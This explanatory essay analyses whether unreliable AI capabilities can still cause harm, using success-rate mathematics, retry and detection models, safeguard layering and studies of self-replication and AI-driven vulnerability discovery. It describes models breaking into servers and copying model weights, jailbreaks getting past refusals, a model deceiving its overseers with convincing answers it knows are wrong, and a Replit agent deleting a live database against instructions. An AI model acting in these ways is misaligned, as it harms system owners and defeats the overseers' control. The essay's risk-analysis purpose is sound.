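# Whether Unreliable AI Capabilities Can Be Dangerous, and Whether Safeguards Can Keep Pace with Rapid Improvement

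## What does it mean for an AI capability to be imperfect?

Some people argue that AI systems that fail as often as current ones do cannot cause serious harm. Others respond that a few successes may be enough, and that failure rates are falling anyway.

Evidence supports each view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, reported that AI systems still made basic errors and lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but that those abilities were improving. Three months later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported how often successive versions of one company's model could break into a deliberately weak test server and install a working AI model there. The May 2025 version succeeded in 6% of attempts, and the February 2026 version succeeded in 81%, excluding runs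 in which it refused.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "can", which the two sides often use in different senses. A system that completes a task once in twenty tries can do it if "can" means succeeding sometimes, but not if it means succeeding reliably.

### Models, weights and agents

A model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a written request, and produces an output, such as text or code. Engineers train it on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model. Some companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others publish it for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

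An agent is a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, with little or no human oversight. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command. The software that lets the model do this is called the harness, or scaffold. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists what a harness may supply, including instructions, tools, memory, checks on the work and rules for recovering from errors. As the AI company Anthropic explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, any test of an agent tests the model and harness together. A poor score therefore does not show how well the same model would do in a better harness.

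### Capability and reliability

A capability is something an AI system can do at least some of the time when it tries. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the system does what it can do, and how bad its failures are. Not all researchers distinguish the two in the same way. For example, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability by average success rate and reliability by success on every repeat of a task.

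*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) gives the fullest breakdown of reliability, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. It looks at whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes when someone rewords the request or a tool breaks, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much damage it does when it fails. The group ran 15 models on two sets of tasks, five times per task. Across about two years of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Reliability did improve in some ways, as newer models judged their own chances of success better and broke fewer rules. Two sets of tasks with one harness each is a narrow base, but the result makes it hard to assume that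 reliability simply follows from capability.

How much an imperfection matters depends on whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but may be unacceptable without that review.

### One agent, two scores

The success rate, p, is the share of independent attempts at a task that succeed. Two other measures extend it to k attempts: pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all of them do. Researchers adopted pass@k for code-writing models because automatic tests can pick the working program out of a batch. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because an airline, for example, needs an agent to handle the same request properly every time.

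If every attempt has the same chance of success and no attempt affects another, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

An agent with p = 0.6 has a 0.4⁵, or about 1%, chance of failing five times in a row, so its pass@5 is 99%. Its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.6⁵, so its pass^5 is about 8%. The agent is very capable for someone who needs one good result and can discard the failures, but more than nine times in ten it will let down someone who needs five customers in a row served correctly. Over ten attempts, the same agent has a pass@10 of 99.99% and a pass^10 of 0.6%.

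The formulas simplify real conditions. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that repeated runs are often not independent, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds that earlier attempts must leave the environment unchanged. A laboratory can reset a test machine after each run, but the owner of a real machine may notice the first failed break-in and block further attempts.

An average score also doesn't show whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or always on the same ones. Suppose an agent scores 60% because it always solves six in ten tasks and never solves the other four. Its pass@5 and pass^5 are then both 60%, and retrying doesn't help. Actual systems fall somewhere between this case and the one the formulas assume. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three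 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent solved about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analysis, shows the same pattern in more recent models. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, solved 54% of a group of 48 tasks at least once in three tries, and 31% on all three. If all 48 tasks had been equally hard for it, a 31% rate of three straight successes would imply a rate of about 97% for at least one success, far above the observed 54%. On another group of 18 tasks, it failed every attempt. The 99% in the example above therefore applies only to tasks the agent sometimes solves, because retrying doesn't help with tasks it never solves.

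### Time horizon

Success also depends on how long the task is. To measure this, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them, then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is shorter because agents do better on shorter tasks. The doubling time is how long it takes the best models' time horizon to double.

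A two-hour time horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they do complete several times faster than people. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon, since measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but that is an extrapolation to the range that matters most for unsupervised, high-stakes work.

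### Three routes to harm

An imperfect system can cause harm in different ways, and its failures contribute differently to each. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts risks by what drives them.

In misuse, a person uses the system for a harmful task, such as helping to attack critical infrastructure. That person supplies the intent and decides whether to try again after a failure, so pass@k is the more natural measure.

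Misalignment means that the system pursues something its developers or operators did not want. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that offers its overseers convincing answers even though it has the information to tell they are wrong. To cause this kind of harm, a system needs both the capability and a propensity, or tendency, to attempt the harmful act. The break-in experiment described above measured only capability, because the researchers instructed the models to break in.

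The remaining route to harm is a mistake, in which the system tries to do what someone asked and gets it wrong. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it lacked the information that the line needed maintenance. Here the failure itself causes the harm, so low reliability is no reason to think the system is safe.

Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, which they treat as a reliability failure. Shah and colleagues use a very broad notion of what it means for a system to act knowingly, so the same event might count as misalignment under their definition. They also describe a fourth source of risk, in which many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault, but they leave it aside because it calls for different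 remedies.

Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to be much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, because ordinary engineering practices (testing, gradual roll-out, keeping agents away from extreme stakes) work well when nobody is trying to defeat them. That seems right, provided operators actually follow those practices.

### Where safeguards act

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from a model. The main kinds act at different stages of a model's development and use, and each has known gaps.

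| Safeguard | When it acts | What it does | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | During training, once the model has its general skills | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Users find wordings that get round it |
| Testing before release | Between training and release | Measures dangerous capabilities and probes the other safeguards for holes | Results do not reliably predict behaviour in real use |
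| Access limits | From release onwards | Restrict risky uses to vetted people and keep the weights from thieves | They lose their force once the weights are public |
| Input and output filters | At each request | Block harmful requests and harmful answers | Some attacks slip past, and the filters cost computing power |
| Monitoring | During and after use | Looks for signs of misuse or harmful behaviour, so that staff can step in | Some misuse looks innocent |

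A jailbreak is a wording or trick that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak is one that works across a wide range of such requests. No single safeguard is reliable on its own, so developers layer several, and an attacker who gets past one still faces the next. For agents, they can add a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent's actions can reach.

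Most of these layers depend on the developer running the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters or monitoring and can train the refusals out of it. The developer can't recall it either, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

Testing is especially important because it often determines whether a developer adds the other safeguards. Shah and colleagues explain that testers at Google DeepMind check whether a model has the capability to cause severe harm. If it scores below a set threshold, the developer can argue that misuse is implausible and that no special protection is needed. This makes the inference from weakness to safety part of company procedure. The reliability of that inference depends partly on how many attempts the testers allow. The agent with p = 0.6 scores 60% if it gets one attempt and 99% if it gets five and needs at least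 one success.

### What counts as self-replication

Self-replication means that an AI agent sets up a working copy of its model and harness on another machine without human help. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) require a working copy to run and respond to instructions, have the same functions as the original (including the ability to copy itself again), and keep going if the original stops. In their experiments, the agent already had access to the second machine. Air and colleagues required the agent to break in first, so the two groups' success rates are not directly comparable.

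Starting extra sessions is a much smaller step than spreading to remote machines. Many agents can launch further agents on a machine they have permission to use, and the machine's owner can stop them all in one place. *SOCK* (2025), a test of replication skills, ranks these abilities from lowest to highest: copying a file, starting a new process, copying into a neighbouring container (a walled-off section of a computer), transferring to a remote machine, and spreading across a network.

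Copying a model's weights out of a company is a separate act, and a human thief can do it too. The stolen file does nothing until someone installs it on suitable hardware and starts it. But copying the weights out may be a necessary first step toward self-replication for a model whose developer keeps them private. Pan and colleagues exclude models that are reachable only through a company's servers, because a "copy" that still calls those servers stops working when the company switches them off. For the 81% result, Air and colleagues had Anthropic's model install the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, because it had no way to transfer its own. The figure therefore measures the skill that self-replication needs, applied to a different model's file.

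Ordinary malware can also spread from machine to machine without help. But a traditional computer worm is usually a small program that follows steps its author fixed in advance, while a self-replicating agent carries a model that can look for a different weakness in each new target. The model makes the agent much larger. The largest model that Air and colleagues used takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two high-end AI chips, which most computers don't have. "Prompt worms" are pieces of text that spread between applications through the language models inside them, but they copy only the text, not the models.

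## How can a capability that usually fails be dangerous?

A success rate describes a single attempt, but most attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k, the pass@k formula.

Take p = 6%, the May 2025 model's success rate in Air and colleagues' break-in experiment. The chance of at least one success is 52% after 12 attempts and 95% after 50. Lower rates mostly mean a longer wait:

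| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 12 attempts | 50 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 39% | 95% |
| 6% | 27% | 52% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If independent attempts each succeed with a small probability p, it takes about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Cutting the success rate to a tenth of its value therefore multiplies the number of attempts needed by about ten, which is a serious obstacle if each attempt takes a month but a minor one if it takes a minute.

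Some security researchers already work this way. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan (2025) describes using OpenAI's o3 model, without a harness, to find an unknown flaw in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Heelan ran the same prompt 100 times. According to Willison (2025), in a link post under the same title, o3 found a flaw that Heelan already knew about in 8 of 100 runs and, with more code in the prompt, found the new one in 1 of 100. If the underlying rate was 1%, a hundred runs had a 63% chance of finding the new flaw, but one success is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably, and Heelan may have been lucky.

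Anthropic has done the same on a larger scale. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the company's Mythos Preview model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total. They uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over the internet's standard connection protocol, and they produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the relevant cost is that of the whole search.

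A score close to zero can also hide successes. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a near 0% success rate at developing exploits (attacks that use a flaw) on its own. Yet in several hundred attempts at known flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced two working exploits, which is enough for a buyer who needs only one.

### Chains of steps

Many attacks, including the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, succeed only if every step succeeds. If each of n steps succeeds with probability s, the whole attack succeeds with probability s^n. An attack with twenty steps, each 90% likely to succeed, works only 12% of the time, so an agent can look good at every step and still usually fail the task.

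Retrying individual steps makes the whole task much more likely to succeed. With one retry, a step fails only if both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time, so all twenty steps succeed 82% of the time. A second retry raises that to 98%.

But the agent will only retry a step if it notices that the step has failed. Otherwise it continues despite the error. If it notices half of its failures, each step succeeds with probability 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9), or 94.5%, and the chain succeeds 32% of the time. The agent also has to be able to repeat the step, which it can't do if it has deleted a file it needed or locked itself out of an account.

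How easily an agent notices its mistakes depends on the task. A wrong password produces an error message, while a misread document may produce none. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examined transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating it. Agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, then checked whether successes got higher ratings than failures. Newer models were generally better at distinguishing the two on customer-service tasks. They were not noticeably better on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks such as web research, and some of the newest were worse.

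A retry can also be worse than the first try. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, showed six small models a record of a tool call that had just failed, together with the error message. The record made the models more likely to write the failed call again, raising its probability among four candidate actions from 6% to 54%. Gumaan traced most of the effect to the text of the call itself, which the models tended to copy. Deleting the record and retrying led to even more exact repeats, since a model given the same input tends to produce the same output. Replacing the failed call with a description of what had gone wrong worked.

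The largest of those models had 1.7 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Bigger models seem to behave better in METR's transcripts, so I would not apply Gumaan's percentages to them.

The general lesson still holds, because a retry helps only if it differs from the previous attempt. If second tries at a failed step succeed half the time, the 82% above falls to 36%.

Few tasks divide into equal steps with equal risks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a version of the chain model that doesn't require them to. It assumes that each extra minute of work, measured in human time, carries the same risk of ending the attempt. The success rate then halves with every fixed increase in task length, and an agent's 80% time horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than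 the 50% horizons. After further analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord concluded that the risk per minute probably declines as a task goes on. Agents do better than the constant-risk model predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that time-horizon curves can't establish this decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve. In Zhao's experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the early steps that the short and long versions shared, so the risk at a given step may grow with the length of the whole task. Whatever the explanation, measured success on long tasks falls more slowly than the constant-risk model implies. Multiplying step probabilities together therefore tends to underestimate the chance that a long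 attack will succeed.

### Getting caught

So far, failures have had no consequences. Now suppose that a defender notices each failed attempt with probability d and then shuts the campaign down. An attempt succeeds with probability p, which ends the campaign in the attacker's favour. With probability (1 − p)d it fails and the defender notices, which ends the campaign the other way. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the attacker is back at the start. The chance that the campaign eventually succeeds is therefore

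p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a 6% chance of success, an attacker who keeps trying has a 76% chance of succeeding before the defender notices a failure when the defender notices 2% of failures, and an 11% chance when the defender notices half of them. The odds are even when the defender notices about 6.4% of failures, because each attempt is then as likely to end in a noticed failure as in a success.

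Making the agent ten times as reliable, with p = 60%, raises the attacker's chance of success from 76% to 99% if the defender notices 2% of failures, and from 11% to 75% if the defender notices half. Reliability matters much more in the second case because the attacker can expect only a couple of attempts before the campaign ends.

Costly failures have a similar effect. Suppose an attempt costs c, a failure brings an extra loss L (such as a seized server or an arrest), and a success is worth V. An attempt is profitable on average if pV is greater than c + (1 − p)L, where p is the chance of success. If 6% of attempts succeed and failures bring no extra loss, a success has to be worth about 17 times the cost of an attempt. Each dollar of extra loss per failure raises that required value by almost 16 dollars. A low success rate therefore protects much better when failures are costly or visible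 than when they are neither.

The formula can overstate the attacker's chances, since fifty failed logins in an hour are easier to notice than one, and d may rise as failures pile up. It can also understate them, because shutting down one campaign rarely stops the person behind it. An attacker with an 11% chance against each of ten organisations has about a 70% chance of getting into at least one, if the outcomes are independent and no organisation warns the others. Self-copying agents could also get extra attempts, since each copy can make its own.

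### When a low success rate is enough

An agent that usually fails can still do serious harm if:

- attempts are cheap in money, time and effort;
- failures don't alert anyone who could stop the next attempt;
- the attacker can tell a success from a failure;
- errors are independent enough that a new attempt has a fresh chance; and
- one success does a lot of harm.

Searching published source code for flaws comes close to meeting all five. Carlini and colleagues ran their agents in containers cut off from the internet, so a thousand failures would have alerted nobody. An attacker can do the same with any software they can download, failing in private as often as necessary and using only the working exploit on the target. An attacker exploring someone else's live network can't practice this way, and a careful defender has a chance to notice each mistake.

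Attempts vary just as widely in the money and time they take. The OpenBSD search averaged under $20 a run, and an attacker with an open-weight model pays only for computing time. But a 6% success rate would hold most people back if they had to make fifty attempts that each took weeks of laboratory work.

It is less clear that the attacker can check the results. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) distinguish the chance that a model produces a correct answer at least once from the chance of picking that answer out. They analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. Someone without an answer key who picks the most common answer would therefore solve about half as many problems as someone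 who can recognise a correct one. Bay and Yearick say good checks exist in only a few areas, including code with a test suite, proofs with a proof checker and numerical problems with an answer key.

Much of hacking is checkable in this sense, since a server either lets an intruder in or doesn't. For flaws in how programs handle memory, Carlini and colleagues used AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects such errors as a program runs. They sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all were genuine. Heelan's search, which gave the model no tools, produced about 50 false reports for every real one, and an expert had to sort them.

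An imperfect checker can still be useful. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), from the company Bud Ecosystem, gives an example in which 1% of proposed findings are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 findings, it accepts 90 correct ones and 99 wrong ones. A system that acted on every accepted finding would be wrong more than half the time, but an attacker would have only 189 findings to look through instead of 10,000. By contrast, a novice with AI-written instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure may have no way to spot a subtle error except by carrying out the procedure, which is slow and expensive.

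Finally, a model that succeeds in a test may still be far from able to cause harm. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. And some harms grow in proportion to the number of successes, so a less reliable capability does less damage. A fraudster whose agent fools 6% of its targets takes roughly a tenth as much money as one whose agent fools 60%.

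### When every attempt fails the same way

Real agents most clearly violate the condition that attempts be independent. If an agent with a 6% average always gets into the same six servers out of a hundred and never into the other 94, fifty attempts on a randomly chosen server have a 6% chance of at least one success, instead of the 95% chance they would have if they were independent.

*Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer* (2025) reports how much repeated attempts helped two coding agents on tasks that required writing a complete piece of a program. USEagent succeeded 6.0% of the time with one attempt and 15.2% with five, while OpenHands barely improved, from 5.5% to 6.5%. If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, five attempts would have raised the success rates to about 27% and 25%. The five-attempt figures are rough because they come from a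 subset of the tasks, and both agents used an old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Larger experiments also suggest that an agent's repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% all five times. If the attempts had been independent and the problems equally hard, it would have solved about 88% at least once and 0.5% all five times. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, the model Doubao got the same low score in all three runs,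 while other models' scores varied widely from run to run.

The formula still holds for a single task. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on mathematics problems and jailbreaks, and the failure rate on each problem or prompt fell with repeated attempts as the formula predicts. The average over many problems improved much more slowly, because a few had such low success rates that they stayed unsolved for a very long time. The apparent correlation between attempts is therefore largely a difference in p between tasks, so estimating the risk to a particular target requires the p for that target rather than an average of 6%.

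A short test can't show whether p, the chance of success per attempt, is tiny or zero on the hard targets, and the difference matters a great deal. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* describes two hypothetical systems with the same average success rate, 10%, and the same correlation between attempts. With enough attempts, one solves every task, while the other stops at 53% because it has no chance on the rest. In practice the ceiling can be high. Bay and Yearick reanalysed data from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated attempts, in which a Llama model solved 27% of competition mathematics problems on an average attempt and 98% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

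Attempts can also interfere with each other. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) argues that a failed attempt left in an agent's context, the text it works from, misleads the next one. A commercial coding agent solved 76.1% of problems on the first try and 81.2% within three tries, compared with the 98.6% expected if the tries were independent. Yang set the one free parameter in his model to reproduce the 81.2%, so the model's close match to these figures isn't evidence for the model. Agents that started afresh each time fell even further short of the rate expected from independent tries, which Yang attributes to some problems being harder than others. That could also explain the first agent's results.

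Starting over also doesn't guarantee an independent chance of success, because attempts that look different can fail from the same misunderstanding. In a 40-run experiment in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), clearing the context of coding agents changed how they failed but did not make them succeed more often. The 38 failed patches that the researchers examined included 37 distinct ones.

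Correlated failure protects a particular target from a particular agent, but it does much less against an attacker who will accept any target. The agent that always gets into the same six servers in a hundred gains nothing from retrying the same server, but if it tries 12 servers picked at random, it has about a 50% chance of getting into at least one. An attacker can also vary the attempts by switching to another model, harness or approach. Carlini and colleagues similarly pointed each agent at a different file so that the agents would not find the same bug hundreds of times.

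### One success or all of them

An attacker can run an agent many times and use only the best result. A company that uses an agent to issue refunds has to accept every result, including the mistakes, and a defender has to stop every attack. A defence that blocks 94% of attempts has only a 5% chance of stopping all of 50 independent attempts. To have a 95% chance, it would need to block 99.9% of attempts. An agent can therefore be too unreliable to sell but still good enough to use in attacks, so poor commercial results are weak evidence that it is harmless.

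The comparison leaves out that defenders can retry too, and that they often have better access to the code. According to Anthropic's first update on Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. A fix also works against every attacker on the machines that install it, though an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed.

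Long attacks give defenders an advantage, because the attacker has to get through every step unnoticed. If a defender has a 5% chance of noticing each step, the chance of noticing at least one of twenty is 64%. Defenders can also limit the number of attempts. An attacker with a 6% chance of success on each try has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty tries, but only a 27% chance if the account locks after five.

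They can also add layers. If one safeguard misses 10% of attacks and a second, independent safeguard misses 10% of the rest, only 1% get through. The weak point is again the assumption of independence. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* warns against multiplying the error rates of two checkers that fail in the same ways. If the second safeguard misses half of what slips past the first, 5% get through. Two filters built on the same model could easily have this problem.

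Carlini and colleagues expect these models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated bug-finding tools did, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term. After a flaw is found, defenders still have to confirm it, write a fix and get people to install it, and more attempts by a model don't necessarily speed that up. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched.

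## When does unreliability reduce risk, and when does it add to it?

An attacker can ignore an agent's failed attempts, but a hospital or a bank has to deal with the consequences. This difference is the starting point for the best-known argument that unreliable AI is less dangerous than it looks, which is that organisations won't put a system they can't trust in charge of anything important.

### Slow adoption

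Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to rely on those products happen at different speeds, and reliance grows most slowly where errors do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most of these still ran on decades-old statistical techniques.

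One reason for the delay is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer during testing.

On this view, a system has to work well in minor jobs before anyone gives it major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it steals them or ignores traffic laws, its owners shut it down and redesign it long before it gets a more consequential job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents trained to maximise a single, badly chosen goal to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. Companies also have commercial reasons for caution. The self-driving company Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than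 its competitor Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

Companies seem to supervise their agents closely. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, a 2026 essay predicting that unreliability will continue to limit AI's effects, cites a study of agents in commercial use in which 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. That figure dates from February 2026 at the latest, and companies may have relaxed their supervision since.

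Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their argument leaves out military AI, and that competition could push companies to deploy systems too early or adoption could outrun regulators. A year later, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they added that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and they estimated that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. Slow adoption therefore protects people from systems that institutions might otherwise trust too early, but it gives them little protection from criminals who download a model.

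### Plans that fall apart

Even a system with harmful aims has to carry them out, and a long plan needs an agent that keeps working towards the same end. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models fail in a consistent direction. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and split the model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, as when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the errors are entirely consistent, to 1, when they are entirely inconsistent.

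Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Even on the same question, longer runs had more incoherent errors than shorter ones, though both were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

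However, incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise even when a model's consistent and random errors both fall. Suppose a model's total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and the share from variance rises from 50% to 80%. The consistent part falls from 0.20 to 0.02, and the random part from 0.20 to 0.08. If the task is an attack that someone requested, the model is now much better at it.

The tasks also had clear right answers, so the experiments could not show what happens when training rewards the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues worry that in such cases a consistent error, built in by the training goal, would dominate as the other errors shrink. Their results give some reason to doubt that current models would pursue a long, coherent plot by accident, but less reason to doubt that training could teach a future model a harmful goal.

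### What the Princeton study measured

Both arguments depend on AI staying unreliable for some time. The most detailed evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues, a group that includes Narayanan and Kapoor. They use twelve metrics to measure four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost | Run each task five times under identical conditions |
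| Robustness | Coping with broken tools; with changed data formats; with reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under each disturbance by normal accuracy, with a maximum score of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task, then compare with the result |
| Safety | How often the agent keeps the rules; how serious its violations are | Have an AI model read the record of each run and grade any violations |

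An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks where it succeeds than on those where it fails. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

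Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, taking 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 of the 50 tasks from τ-bench's simulated airline desk. They left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. To test robustness, they made tools fail with a probability of 20% and had another model write five rewordings of every instruction. Where they could, they also switched off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

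If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency for that task is (2p̂ − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric is meant to measure reliability separately from capability, and an agent that always fails at a task is at least predictable.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It excludes safety because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

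The first version of the study, from early 2026, covered 14 models released over 18 months, and the final version covers 15 released over about 24. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group also corrected a consistency formula that had wrongly given a zero to every task with mixed results, and blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including online copies. The study's main conclusion still held after these corrections. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors, but no more reliable on GAIA and only slightly more reliable on τ-bench. Stronger models have come out since.

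On the tracker, the least accurate agent gets 16.7% of tasks right and has a reliability score of 0.69. The most accurate gets 80.0% right and scores 0.85. The two scales are hard to compare because reliability starts high, since agents get credit for failing consistently and nearly all of them cope well with broken tools. It is fairer to compare how far each measure is from perfect. Between these two agents, the failure rate falls by about three quarters and the shortfall in reliability falls by about half, so reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

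Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent capable enough to be 100% accurate would also be reliable, but they think the point has little practical value while agents are far from that accuracy. Two agents with the same accuracy can also pose different risks. If an agent always fails on the same kinds of task, its operator can avoid giving it those tasks, which is impossible when the failures occur on different kinds of task each time.

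In *New Paper*, their summary of the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being an issue. They note that a straight line through their results reaches perfect reliability in three years, but they reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. Going from 90% to 99.999% would take four such cuts. Their expectation is plausible, but their data cover too short a period to confirm it.

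### Damage without a bad aim

The same researchers also argue that unreliability is itself a danger. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had asked for advice on the security of AI agents, including attacks, planted backdoors, and the possibility that a model nobody has tampered with might still threaten the systems it works on. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) focuses on the last of these.

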